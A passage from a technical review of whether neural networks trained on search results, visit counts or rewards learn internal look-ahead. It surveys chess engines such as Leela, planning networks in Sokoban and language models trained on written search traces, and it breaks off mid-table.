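The largest network, which had 270 million parameters and predicted action values, solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it learned an approximation of Stockfish's search algorithm. The results rule out a simple lookup of stored positions, but a network could also evaluate new positions by combining familiar patterns. One of their smaller networks had a Lichess rating of 2,054 in normal chess but only 1,539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The rules for moving pieces are almost the same, so the drop suggests that the network relied heavily on familiar arrangements.

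### The comparison with Leela

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included T82, which they mistakenly describe as convolutional.

| Program | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| T82, raw policy | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| T82, value head on every move | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| 270-million-parameter network, action values | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| T82, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

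The network trained on Stockfish's evaluations matched T82's raw policy in playing strength, but it needed a forward pass for every legal move. When T82 also rated every move, it was 119 Elo stronger than the Stockfish-trained network. The Stockfish-trained network reached a rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which isn't comparable with the tournament ratings.

Leela's networks have since surpassed the one trained by Ruoss and colleagues. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network trained on recorded Leela games in which the engine searched 600 positions per move. Its raw policy was rated 2,374, compared with 2,299 for the earlier network, and used about one fifty-sixth as much computation per move.

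The networks also differ in design and training positions, so this lead of 75 Elo doesn't show that visit counts are the better target. Monroe and colleagues gave theirs a new way of representing how squares relate to each other, which alone added 83 Elo in a test on small networks. The comparison does show that a network can play strongly without training on visit counts.

It remains unclear whether the Stockfish-trained network looks ahead. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports that a linear probe can read from the network's activations whether a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing its king). Changing the activations along the probe's direction altered the predicted values, but control experiments weakened the case that the network uses pin information specifically. Even a clearer result would not have been evidence of look-ahead, because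 a pin is a fact about the current position.

### Two mismatches between search targets and play without search

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) began with BT4, the Leela network in which Lin and colleagues had traced separate computations for competing moves. They identified two ways in which learning from search prepares a network poorly for playing without it.

The targets are mismatched because visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move for a player who can't search. Some of the noise comes from exploration, as Soemers and colleagues had pointed out. The best move can also depend on how well the player will play the rest of the game. Suppose a sacrifice wins if the player finds the follow-up and loses otherwise, while a quiet move has an expected score of 0.6. A program with search will find the follow-up, so the target gives the sacrifice more weight.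 A raw policy that finds the follow-up only half the time scores 0.5 on average with the sacrifice and would do better with the quiet move.

The training positions come from games played with search. A policy playing without search makes more mistakes, so it reaches positions that those games rarely contain. Expert iteration in Hex avoided this problem because the apprentice, the network being trained, played the games.

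The mismatch in positions is a more likely cause of T82's forgotten puzzles than the target mismatch, which Miłosz and colleagues use them to illustrate. Sandmann and colleagues found that the search target favours the right move in nearly all of these puzzles.

### Self-play with a penalty for forgetting moves

To remove both mismatches, Miłosz and colleagues let BT4 play against itself with one forward pass per move and trained it on the results. After each move, the program compares the player's prospects before and after:

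A(s,a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v is the value head's expected score for the player to move, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½, and s′ is the position after the move. If the player's expected score is 0.5 before a sacrifice and the opponent's is 0.1 after it, then A is 0.4, and training makes the sacrifice more probable. The actual result of the game replaces v(s′) only on the last move, so most of the training signal comes from the network's own evaluation one ply later.

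This kind of training can only reinforce moves that the policy tries. If the probability of a good move falls to almost zero, the program stops playing it and can't discover its value. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over all legal moves, including terrible ones. Miłosz and colleagues instead penalise the policy for dropping moves that the original network considered promising. The policy loss is

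−A(s,a) · log π(a|s) + β · KL(π_base‖π)

where π_base is the original policy, π is the policy being trained, and β is 0.01 in the main experiment.

The prior comes first in the KL divergence, as in the formula Grill and colleagues found behind AlphaZero's visit counts, so the penalty has no upper limit. Suppose the prior gave two moves 50% each and the new policy gives them 99% and 1%. The penalty is 1.61 nats before multiplying by β. With the policies swapped, it would be 0.64 nats and could never exceed 0.69, so the new policy could abandon the second move with only a small penalty.

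The penalty works only if the original policy gives some probability to several good moves. Miłosz and colleagues argue that training on visit counts encourages this, because the search spreads its simulations over every reasonable move. A network trained only on best moves would probably give less probability to other good moves, so the penalty would have less to preserve.

The program also adjusts how randomly it plays by setting the sampling temperature to the entropy of the predicted chances of a win, draw and loss, which is at most 1.10. In one endgame with a mate in one, BT4 gave the mate 69% and a useless check 27%. The temperature was 0.008, so the program almost always played the mate. In a balanced opening the temperature was 0.89, and the policy hardly changed.

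### Puzzle accuracy and playing strength

Training lasted 2,000 steps and used about two million positions. Miłosz and colleagues then tested the raw policies on 100,000 puzzles, on a separate set of 20,000 hard puzzles, and in games. They also trained a control network for the same number of steps on puzzle solutions alone. All the self-play results below use the adjustable temperature.

| Further training | Puzzles | Hard puzzles | Elo relative to BT4 |
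|---|---|---|---|
| None (BT4) | 93.9% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Self-play, no penalty | 94.1% | 60.5% | +10 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 |
| Self-play, KL penalty with policies swapped | 94.8% | 62.7% | +16 |
| Self-play, KL penalty as above | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

The new penalty raised puzzle accuracy by one percentage point, and accuracy on forced mates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength matched or slightly exceeded BT4's. The small differences in strength may not replicate, because the self-play networks' ratings have a margin of error of about 8 Elo, each network comes from a single training run, and the reported settings are the best of several. Other forms of self-play produced similar gains on mates in four, and a version with a fixed temperature and no penalty also reached 81%.

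The penalty had a clearer effect on how the policies spread their probability. After self-play without a penalty, the network put 99.9% of its probability for the first four plies of a game on a single sequence of moves. If BT4 sampled its moves from its policy, its geometric mean probability of playing the whole solution to a hard puzzle would be 0.20. The new penalty raised this to 0.24, and the swapped version lowered it to 0.18. With no penalty it was 0.01, because the network had come to put almost all its probability on a wrong move in some puzzles.

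The network trained on puzzle solutions improved most on puzzles but scored only 22% in games against BT4. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to training on a fixed set of positions that differ from those the network reaches in its own games. A puzzle always has a winning move, often a sacrifice or a check. A network that learns to expect such moves will solve more puzzles and misplay ordinary positions. Puzzle accuracy can therefore rise a great deal without the network getting better at calculating.

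### New look-ahead or a new ranking?

To find out which errors self-play had corrected, Miłosz and colleagues examined the 6,840 puzzle positions where BT4 chose a wrong move. In 71% of them, BT4 had ranked the right move second. The network trained with the new penalty corrected 1,595 of the errors, and whether it corrected an error depended strongly on how much probability BT4 had given the right move.

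| BT4's probability for the right move | Errors | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 390 | 0% |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 0.30 | 2,208 | about 41% |

In the corrected positions, BT4 had favored the wrong move over the right one by a median of only 6.5 percentage points, compared with 24 points in the positions that stayed wrong. Miłosz and colleagues call this near-miss promotion. They suggest that self-play may reverse the kind of override seen in T82's last layers, but they did not compare BT4's layers before and after training.

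The value head probably supplied much of the correction. Miłosz and colleagues illustrate six corrected positions, and in five of them BT4's value head already scored the right move clearly higher than the move BT4 preferred, when given the position after each. In one of these, a queen sacrifice leads to mate in three. The value head gave the player a 100% expected score after the sacrifice and at most 62% after the alternatives, yet the policy ranked the sacrifice third. Self-play can transfer this knowledge to the policy head by trying the sacrifice and comparing the evaluations. The policy head then predicts in one forward pass a move that the value head could previously identify as best only from the positions one ply later.

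It could do so by looking further ahead or by giving more weight to features it had already computed. The small gaps between the moves and the short training both favour the second explanation. But better look-ahead would also correct near misses first, because they need the smallest change, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

The improvement on longer mates could also come from a slightly better ranking of moves at each step, without the network looking any further ahead. A mate in four counts as solved only if the network finds a correct move four times in a row. If each move were equally difficult, raising the accuracy per move from 93.7% to 95.0% would raise the share of mates in four solved from 77% to 81%.

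The program fails to recover moves below 0.05 because it tries them too rarely to learn much about them in 2,000 steps. This failure doesn't show a limit on what self-play could teach. Suppose BT4 gives a move a probability of 3%, and the move's value is 0.3 higher than every other move's. With β at 0.01 and accurate values, the policy that best balances value against the penalty would give this move about 97%. Much longer training on rewards can also do more than re-rank moves. In the puzzle game Sokoban, it has produced networks that plan internally without ever imitating a search.

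## Sokoban: planning learned from reward alone

Most research on Sokoban, the puzzle of pushing boxes onto targets, uses levels with four boxes and four targets on a small walled grid. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, which uses neither search nor a model of the game. The networks learned only from rewards: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 for every step. A network that solves a level in 40 steps therefore receives up to 13.6 points. If it gets one box stuck and places the other three, the level runs to its limit of 120 steps and the network receives only 1.8.

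### A recurrent network with time to compute

Their best network was the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a layer with a memory that lasts from one step of the game to the next. Because it computes with convolutions, each square of the board has its own place in the memory. The main version of the DRC stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before every move, with each run called a "tick". This gives the network nine layers of computation per move, and it can build on earlier computation at the next move.

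The DRC has a policy head and a value head, as AlphaZero's network does, but its policy learns differently. After the player takes action *a*, training changes the parameters in the direction

(g − v(h)) · ∇ log π(a|h)

where h is everything the network has observed in the level so far, v(h) is its value estimate, and g is the return that followed, estimated partly from the network's own later values. An action becomes more probable if it led to a better return than the network expected. A search target gives a probability for every legal move, whereas this update uses one action and one number.

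The table shows the share of new levels that several networks solved after 20 million and one billion steps of training. The last two networks have planning steps built into their design.

| Network | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| Residual network | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Recurrent network without a spatial memory | 5% | 74% |
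| I2A (simulates possible futures) | 21% | 84% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

The residual network had about 26 times as many parameters as the DRC. The DRC also performed well on levels unlike those in training. With seven boxes instead of four, its solve rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a version with one layer and one tick.

Guez and colleagues then made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board doesn't change during these steps, so any improvement must come from computing for longer on the same input. On harder levels, which a weaker network had failed ten times, the DRC solved about 5% more with these extra steps. The recurrent network without a spatial memory did not improve.

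A DRC also learns to take extra time without being forced to. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network often walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more computation before it pushed a box. Training encouraged this even though every step slightly reduces the reward.

We would expect all of this from a planner, but a network that gradually refined a set of heuristics might behave the same way. Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone and did not look inside the network.

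### Reading the plan from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a DRC that solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that it might plan with two facts about each square:

- **Approach direction:** whether the player will step onto the square later in the level, and from which side.
- **Push direction:** whether the player will push a box off the square later in the level, and which way.

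Both facts depend on what the network does next, so they can't be known for certain until the level is over. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict them from the 32 numbers a layer stores for the square. They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 if a probe finds every case with no false alarms. For push direction, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. For approach direction, probes on the third layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84. Probes given only what was on the square never scored above 0.31.

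When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, the network first routes two boxes to the same target and then reroutes one of them. The network found another route when a new wall blocked a planned one mid-level, but it sometimes kept its old plan when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut.

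These revisions suggest that the network checks whether its routes will work, but they are selected examples from hand-made levels. A more systematic test used levels with a corridor that has one box beside a target at its entrance and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. The network needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, and one, two and three extra steps for corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares.

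Distance alone could explain part of this pattern, because convolutions mostly pass information between neighbouring squares. But the probes also show the player's planned path growing backward from the far end of the corridor during the extra steps. When the path reaches the entrance, the network changes its plan for the first box.

### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues altered them. A probe has a vector w for each class, such as "left" or "never", and adding this vector to a square's activations g makes the network represent the square accordingly:

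g′ = g + w

The experiment used 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which one box could. Without intervention, the network takes the short path. The intervention marked the short path as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long one. It succeeded if the network then solved the level using the long path. The table compares the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar size.

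| Layer | Player's path, probe vectors | Player's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A second experiment is harder to explain by saying that the edit merely works like a roadblock, as marking a path as "never" could. Bush and colleagues made 200 more corridor levels, none of which the network could solve without extra steps. They added a single arrow to the target at the entrance, meaning that the player would walk through it. The arrow concerned only the player, yet in many levels the network now pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. The arrow replaced the missing computation, and the network itself derived what the arrow implied for the box. The effect was strong when they added the arrow in the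 second layer and weaker in the third.

The plans also developed alongside the benefit from extra computation. Over the first 50 million training steps, the better the probes could read the two facts from the network, the more it gained from extra computation steps.

### How the network extends and prunes a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning to particular weights in a DRC. Its three layers have 96 channels in total, each storing one number per square. Of these, 59 are called path channels and can be read without a probe, because a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction.

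To test the labels, the researchers erased the information that channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

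The network builds a route in these channels step by step:

1. Convolution kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate a few squares next to each box, the player and each target.
2. Other kernels extend the activation one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker kernels pass it to a channel for a different direction, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.
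3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The kernels that extend routes also carry these numbers back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets an alternative grow. This is a form of backtracking.
4. If two routes leave a box in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

Two changes to the weights support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, the network could maintain longer routes and solved a level on a 40×40 board, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They also found extension kernels and suppression in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

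The kernels contain part of a model of the game, because they encode where each push leads and which pushes are impossible. The network was not trained to predict the next position. The process also compares alternatives, which makes it closer to search than following a single line.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, because it searches for plans using an objective of its own. It scores each route by the strength of the route's activation. Unlike the training reward, this score ignores the route's length. The network usually chooses short routes only because they connect to a target sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Whether such a score is an objective is partly a matter of definition, but the network clearly selects between plans it has built itself.

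### A search built into the network

A year before the DRC, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, had tried the opposite approach in Sokoban. An MCTSnet has the structure of Monte Carlo tree search, but small networks replace its hand-written formulas. Each position in the tree has a memory vector instead of a visit count and a Q-value. One network chooses which branch to follow, and another creates the vector for a new position. A third carries information back towards the root by updating each vector h on the path:

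h ← h + u · f

Here f is a change computed from the vectors for the position and the next position, along with the action and reward between them, and u is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how much of the change to apply. After the last simulation, a final network turns the root's vector into move probabilities. Every new position is computed using the actual rules of the game.

MCTSnet learned to predict an expert's actions, using the same loss as for the chosen-action targets in Hex. Ordinary gradients can't train the choice of branches, so MCTSnet learned that part with REINFORCE, which rewarded each simulation that brought the prediction closer to the expert's action.

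With 25 simulations per move, the MCTSnet solved 84% of levels. Ordinary MCTS with a learned value network solved about 30% with the same number of simulations and needed 20 times as many to match the MCTSnet. Adding a policy network and a rule like PUCT raised ordinary MCTS to about 65%. The MCTSnet also did better than a copy whose simulator always returned the current position, so it was using information from the tree.

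MCTSnet imitates an expert's decisions and looks ahead, but we can't tell from it whether imitation leads to look-ahead, because its designers built in the tree and a simulator provided the future positions. The DRC had to develop its own way of representing future moves. The DRC's higher solve rate doesn't show that its approach is better, because the two programs learned from different kinds and amounts of data.

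### Recurrence, irreversible moves and spare computation

The DRC learned to plan internally without search targets, which weakens any argument that Leela's look-ahead must come from training on visit counts. The MuZero variant solved no Sokoban puzzles until it had deeper search targets, whereas the DRC solves nearly all its levels without any search targets.

Recurrence is one feature that could matter more than the target. A recurrent network can learn a rule for extending a route once and apply it at every tick, whereas a network without recurrence has to learn it again in each layer. This would help explain why the DRC learned so much faster than the residual network. But recurrence may not be essential. Bush and colleagues also probed a residual network with 24 blocks and no memory. Its plans for the boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its plans for the player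 up to about the sixteenth. Adding probe vectors changed its behaviour too. These results, which they regard as preliminary, are the most relevant to look-ahead within a single forward pass, because a DRC can spread its planning over several moves.

Planning is valuable in Sokoban because moves can be irreversible, and one bad push can lose most of the reward for a level. In chess, by contrast, T82 can override its own look-ahead in unusual positions with hardly any effect on its average loss. None of the Sokoban experiments directly tested whether irreversible moves are why the networks learn to plan, for instance by letting the player pull boxes as well as push them. In a small version of Pac-Man, where most moves can be undone, Bush and colleagues found weaker signs of planning in a DRC. Their probes could predict where the player would go in the next 16 steps, but not its path for the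 rest of the game. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent networks that forage for food and avoid predators, also without a built-in model of the world.

Extra computation also matters. The DRC can wait and compute for longer before it pushes a box, and the reward for solving the level makes this worthwhile. A chess network trained on visit counts has only one pass per position, and its loss provides no way to get more.

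The two games also differ in ways that make planning easier to learn in Sokoban. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan doesn't need to allow for replies. A box moves one square at a time, so its route is a chain of neighbouring squares, which suits convolutions well, whereas a chess piece can cross the board in one move. The evidence for planning also differs between the games. Probes decoded the DRC's plans in ordinary levels, and in their earlier study Taufeeque and colleagues could predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. The look-ahead found in Leela covers a few plies in carefully selected puzzles.

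The DRC differs from Leela in too many ways to replace the missing controlled comparison of Leela's training targets, but Sokoban would be a good place to run such a comparison. In 2019, Guez and colleagues also trained DRCs to imitate an expert policy, but they compared only how accurately the networks predicted its actions. Probing a DRC trained on search targets and one trained on reward would show whether search targets make the plans more accurate or make them appear earlier in training.

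## Language models: imitating search results and imitating written searches

A language model can get more computation by writing more text, much as a DRC in Sokoban can by waiting before it pushes a box. The model runs a forward pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and every pass can use all the text so far. It can write down a line of play, find that it fails and try another. Look-ahead can then happen in the text, while each forward pass works out only a small step.

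Result imitation and trace imitation can share the same loss here, the cross-entropy of each token given the problem and the earlier tokens:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | problem, x_1, …, x_(t−1))

In result imitation, the text x contains only the solution, while in trace imitation it contains the steps of the search followed by the solution. Only trace imitation therefore directly trains the model to write the steps.

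The arithmetic game Countdown shows the difference. The player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. From 74, 24, 36 and 44, one way to reach 18 is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. A model trained on solutions has to write a correct first step, such as 74 + 24, before writing anything about later steps. To do this reliably on new problems, it needs internal look-ahead or a good heuristic. A model trained on search traces can instead begin with 74 + 44 = 118, find that 118, 24 and 36 can't make 18, and go back.

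### Searchformer and Stream of Search

In *Beyond A**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on written records of A*, a classic algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of positions to examine and always picks the one with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. Each record has a "create" line for every position added to the list and a "close" line for every position examined, both including the two costs. The record ends with the optimal plan. They trained other models on the same problems with only the plans.

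On mazes, the trace models did much better when training data was scarce. For over 90% of new mazes, they reproduced a text thousands of tokens long without a single error. The gap was smaller on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes:

| Training text | Parameters | Puzzles solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| Traces and plans | 45 million | 90.8% |
| Traces and plans, then three rounds of shortening | 45 million | 93.7% |
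| Plans only | 175 million | 90.0% |
| Traces and plans | 175 million | 93.2% |
| Plans only | 757 million | 92.2% |

The shortening rounds produced Searchformer. In each round, the current model wrote 32 searches for every training puzzle. If the shortest search that ended in an optimal plan was shorter than the original trace, it replaced that trace. The model then trained on the new collection. This resembles expert iteration, except that the expert is the model itself, sampled many times and filtered. After three rounds, its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. The model may have learned to do more of the computation inside each forward pass, or to skip steps that A* didn't need. Lehnert and colleagues did not examine its activations to find out which.

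*Stream of Search* (SoS; Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applied trace imitation to Countdown. It trained a model on 500,000 written searches by 12 strategies, including the failed attempts. Only 57% of these searches reached the target. The model solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for a model trained on 500,000 correct solutions. The trace model had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers, which ordinary search code does exactly, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search.

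Further training improved the searches. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own successful searches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct and short searches raised it by about 6. The improved models solved roughly 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original searches had failed. They also solved about 4% of problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve, so they were not limited to copying their training data. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a follow-up method that inserts steps from a correct solution into the model's own failed searches. The new traces stay close to what the model would write anyway, which should make them easier to learn.

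### Comparing traces and solutions at equal cost

A model that writes out a search uses far more computation per problem than one that writes only a solution. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) corrected for this by letting the solution-only model try each problem many times. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, which is a fair test only where a program can check answers with little computation. With equal computation, the solution-only model did better on Countdown, and the model that wrote out its search did better on hard Sudoku puzzles, which need much deeper searches.

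In Countdown, the trace model learned the weaknesses of the depth-first search that produced its data. It tended to hit many dead ends on the same problems as that search, whereas the solution-only model solved most of its problems within ten attempts. Increasing the parameter count from 3 million to 144 million helped the solution-only model but not the trace model, whose performance was already close to the limit set by its traces.

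Full traces may also reduce internal look-ahead, because a network that writes out every step has little need to compute any of them internally. Qin and colleagues tested this by removing one intermediate step from the Countdown traces, so that the model had to make a longer jump in its written search. With the shortened traces, it performed about as well as the solution-only model. Traces with gaps can therefore put some pressure on a network to look ahead, although the test did not show how the model made the jump.

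Reinforcement learning then let the trace model depart from its original search strategy. With the longest searches, it solved nearly 70% of problems, compared with 57% for the depth-first search that generated its training data. Reinforcement learning also made the solution-only model much better at solving problems on the first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra attempts helped little.

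Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, removed much more of the trace. They used the Searchformer mazes and, each time an example came up in training, chose at random how much to leave out. They might drop the "close" lines, the costs as well, or also 30% of the "create" lines. In 5% of cases, they dropped the whole trace. They counted a maze as solved if at least one of 64 attempts found an optimal plan:

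| Training text, 30×30 mazes | Writes a search first | Writes only the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete traces | 93.3% | – |
| Plans only | – | 30% |
| Traces with random omissions | 97.6% | 80% |

The model trained with omissions also wrote searches that were 45.5% shorter than those of the model trained on complete traces. The last column, which is more relevant to internal look-ahead, compares two models of the same size that learned from the same 100,000 mazes. Training on traces greatly improved the plans a model could write without a search. Predicting the search may have taught the network features, such as which corridors lead towards the goal, that it could also use when it wrote only the plan. Su and colleagues did not test whether the network represented later steps before writing the first one.

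A model can also be trained in both ways, one after the other. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) first teaches a model to backtrack in its text, then trains it on the results of its own searches so that it answers better without searching.

### Written search trees in chess

Trace imitation also works in chess. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on game positions and engine evaluations, then fine-tuned it on written minimax trees. The model played better when it wrote larger trees. In one position it first gave the highest value to a losing or drawing move, but found the only winning move after writing out what could follow its top three choices. Schultz and colleagues call this internal search because no outside program controls it. It is not internal look-ahead in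 the sense used for Leela, because the model writes out the future positions as text. They also used the model from before fine-tuning in a conventional MCTS. With 2,000 simulations, this raised its estimated rating from 2,923 to 3,209.

Latent reasoning models compute in several steps rather than a single pass, but they carry the intermediate results forward as activations instead of writing them out as text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. Its accuracy was 34% higher on the questions where it switched. Those questions may have differed in other ways, and a model can change its answer without representing the consequences of a future move.

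### Self-play search distillation

AlphaZero's policy network learns from visit counts, but a language model can also learn from a short written account of what a search found. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used such accounts to train language models on board games, then tested the models on new games and mathematics.

The searches came from small MuZero-style networks, one each for Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess. Each game began with up to eight random moves, then the network played both sides, using 50 simulations per move. For each position, the program recorded the chosen move, the visit distribution, the values and some of the lines the search had explored. It replayed these lines with the actual rules to make sure they were legal.

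The resulting text gives the chosen move and may include a comparison with the most visited alternative and one reply by the opponent. The program makes the comparison only if the chosen move has a Q-value at least 0.05 higher or leads to a better final result. In one Connect Four example, the text describes column 4 as better than the tempting column 7 and adds that a reply in column 1 doesn't end the game. The text contains no visit counts or Q-values and only a small part of the search's reasoning, so this is closer to result imitation than to trace imitation. A fifth of the training examples are instead questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

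The main training method is on-policy self-distillation. The student, a language model, is given only the position and writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy of a language model, is also given the search account and assigns probabilities to every possible next token at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities p towards the teacher's probabilities q by reducing KL(q‖p) at each point. The paper gives this KL divergence as the loss, but its appendix lists a mixed divergence for the main experiments and reports that training collapsed with KL(q‖p) alone. As in expert iteration, the student learns from situations it creates. But the student never guides the search, so the expert doesn't improve as the student does.

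Molfetta and colleagues compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the search accounts. They also ran a control that used self-distillation with moves and explanations from a simple rule-based player, which did not search. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model:

| Training | Average on six mathematics tests | Legal moves in new games | Wins in new games |
|---|---|---|---|
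| None | 24.1 | 65.0% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning on search accounts | 30.3 | 34.9% | 20% |
| Self-distillation, rule-based player | 33.9 | 70.1% | 35% |
| Self-distillation, search accounts | 36.6 | 75.1% | 45% |

The control produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics and 20 of the 30 points gained in win rate, so most of the improvement didn't require search. Practice at reading problems and answering in the required format may explain some of it. The remaining 2.7 points in mathematics are weak evidence for a benefit from search, because the main training setting scored only 31.9 when Molfetta and colleagues evaluated it differently. The rule-based player also supplied different positions, so the control changed more than the source of the moves.

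Results for other models were mixed. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to reason at length before answering, its win rate rose from 53.7% to 62.7% with search accounts and to 55.8% with the rule-based player, but its average mathematics score hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate rose from 45% to 50% with either source, but it did not improve in mathematics.

Molfetta and colleagues also checked the models' moves with new searches. The trained model's wins were associated with moves the search preferred, which suggests that it learned to choose such moves. But the model could write before answering, so this doesn't show that it looked ahead within a forward pass.

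### A solver that stopped needing its search

A program may not need its search component if its network learns to predict the result directly. In *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, Komissarov (2026) found this in a small transformer that solves logic puzzles. The transformer isn't a language model, but it shows what can happen when a network is trained to predict the solution rather than the steps.

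The program lists the digits still possible for each Sudoku cell, and the network removes digits from these lists. If some cells remain undecided, the program guesses a digit and continues. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back or starts again. It only gives a grid as an answer if the grid passes an exact check. Komissarov added a learned rule for choosing where to guess, proper backtracking, and a shared record of rejected grids.

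The training target for each cell is the set of digits that appear there in any known solution consistent with the current grid. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so the target is the complete solution from the first step. The loss therefore rewards the network for filling in the whole grid at once, with no extra reward for working through it in order.

On 6×6 puzzles with 20 clues, one forward pass filled every blank cell in all 180 test puzzles. On harder puzzles with 14 clues, the program solved the same 137 of 180 with each of six combinations of search methods. In all 43 failures, the first pass had removed a digit that belonged to the solution. The program never restores a removed digit, so no later search could succeed. Better search still reduced the number of wrong grids sent to the checker from 74,864 to 50.

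Komissarov fixed the failures by changing the predictions instead of the search. He ran the network several times with the digits relabelled and kept every digit that at least one run had kept. With eight relabellings, the program solved all 180 of the harder puzzles. On 9×9 puzzles with 25 clues, randomly relabelling the digits during training raised accuracy from below 1% to 96.5%, and there was again no difference between the search methods.

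The finding covers only small networks and Sudoku puzzles with enough clues to determine a single solution. Relabelling or rearranging the grid could also turn all 180 solutions in the standard 6×6 test, and 179 of the 180 in the harder 6×6 test, into a training solution, but this was not true of any 9×9 test solution. The network could still look ahead internally when it answers in one pass, because it repeats its layers several times within the pass and might work through the puzzle in steps hidden from the outside program.

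Search did improve accuracy when the same kind of network had to colour a graph from scratch with three colours, so that connected points differed. Swapping two colours in any solution gives another solution, so at the start every point could have any colour and the ideal target rules out none. On the sparsest graphs tested, the first pass settled only 1.4% of the points. Backtracking then solved 2.9 percentage points more problems than restarting, averaged over three training runs.

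## Does imitating search press a network to look ahead?

The training schemes differ in what the policy network learns from, how far ahead a program searched to produce it, and whether the loss also covers later positions. In the table, a step is one ply in a board game and one action elsewhere.

| Network | What the policy learns from | External look-ahead behind it | Trains directly on later positions? | Findings inside the network |
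|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex networks (expert iteration, AlphaZero) | Visit shares or a close equivalent | Many steps | No | Patterns such as the bridge; look-ahead untested |
| Leela's T82 | Visit shares | Many steps | No | The third and fifth moves of a line affect the choice; the seventh barely does |
| Gumbel AlphaZero | Prior reweighted by Q-values | One step in short searches, more in long ones | No | Untested |
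| MuZero | Visit shares | Many steps, in a learned model | Yes, up to five steps, given the actions | Later boards readable once the model receives the moves; look-ahead in the raw policy untested |
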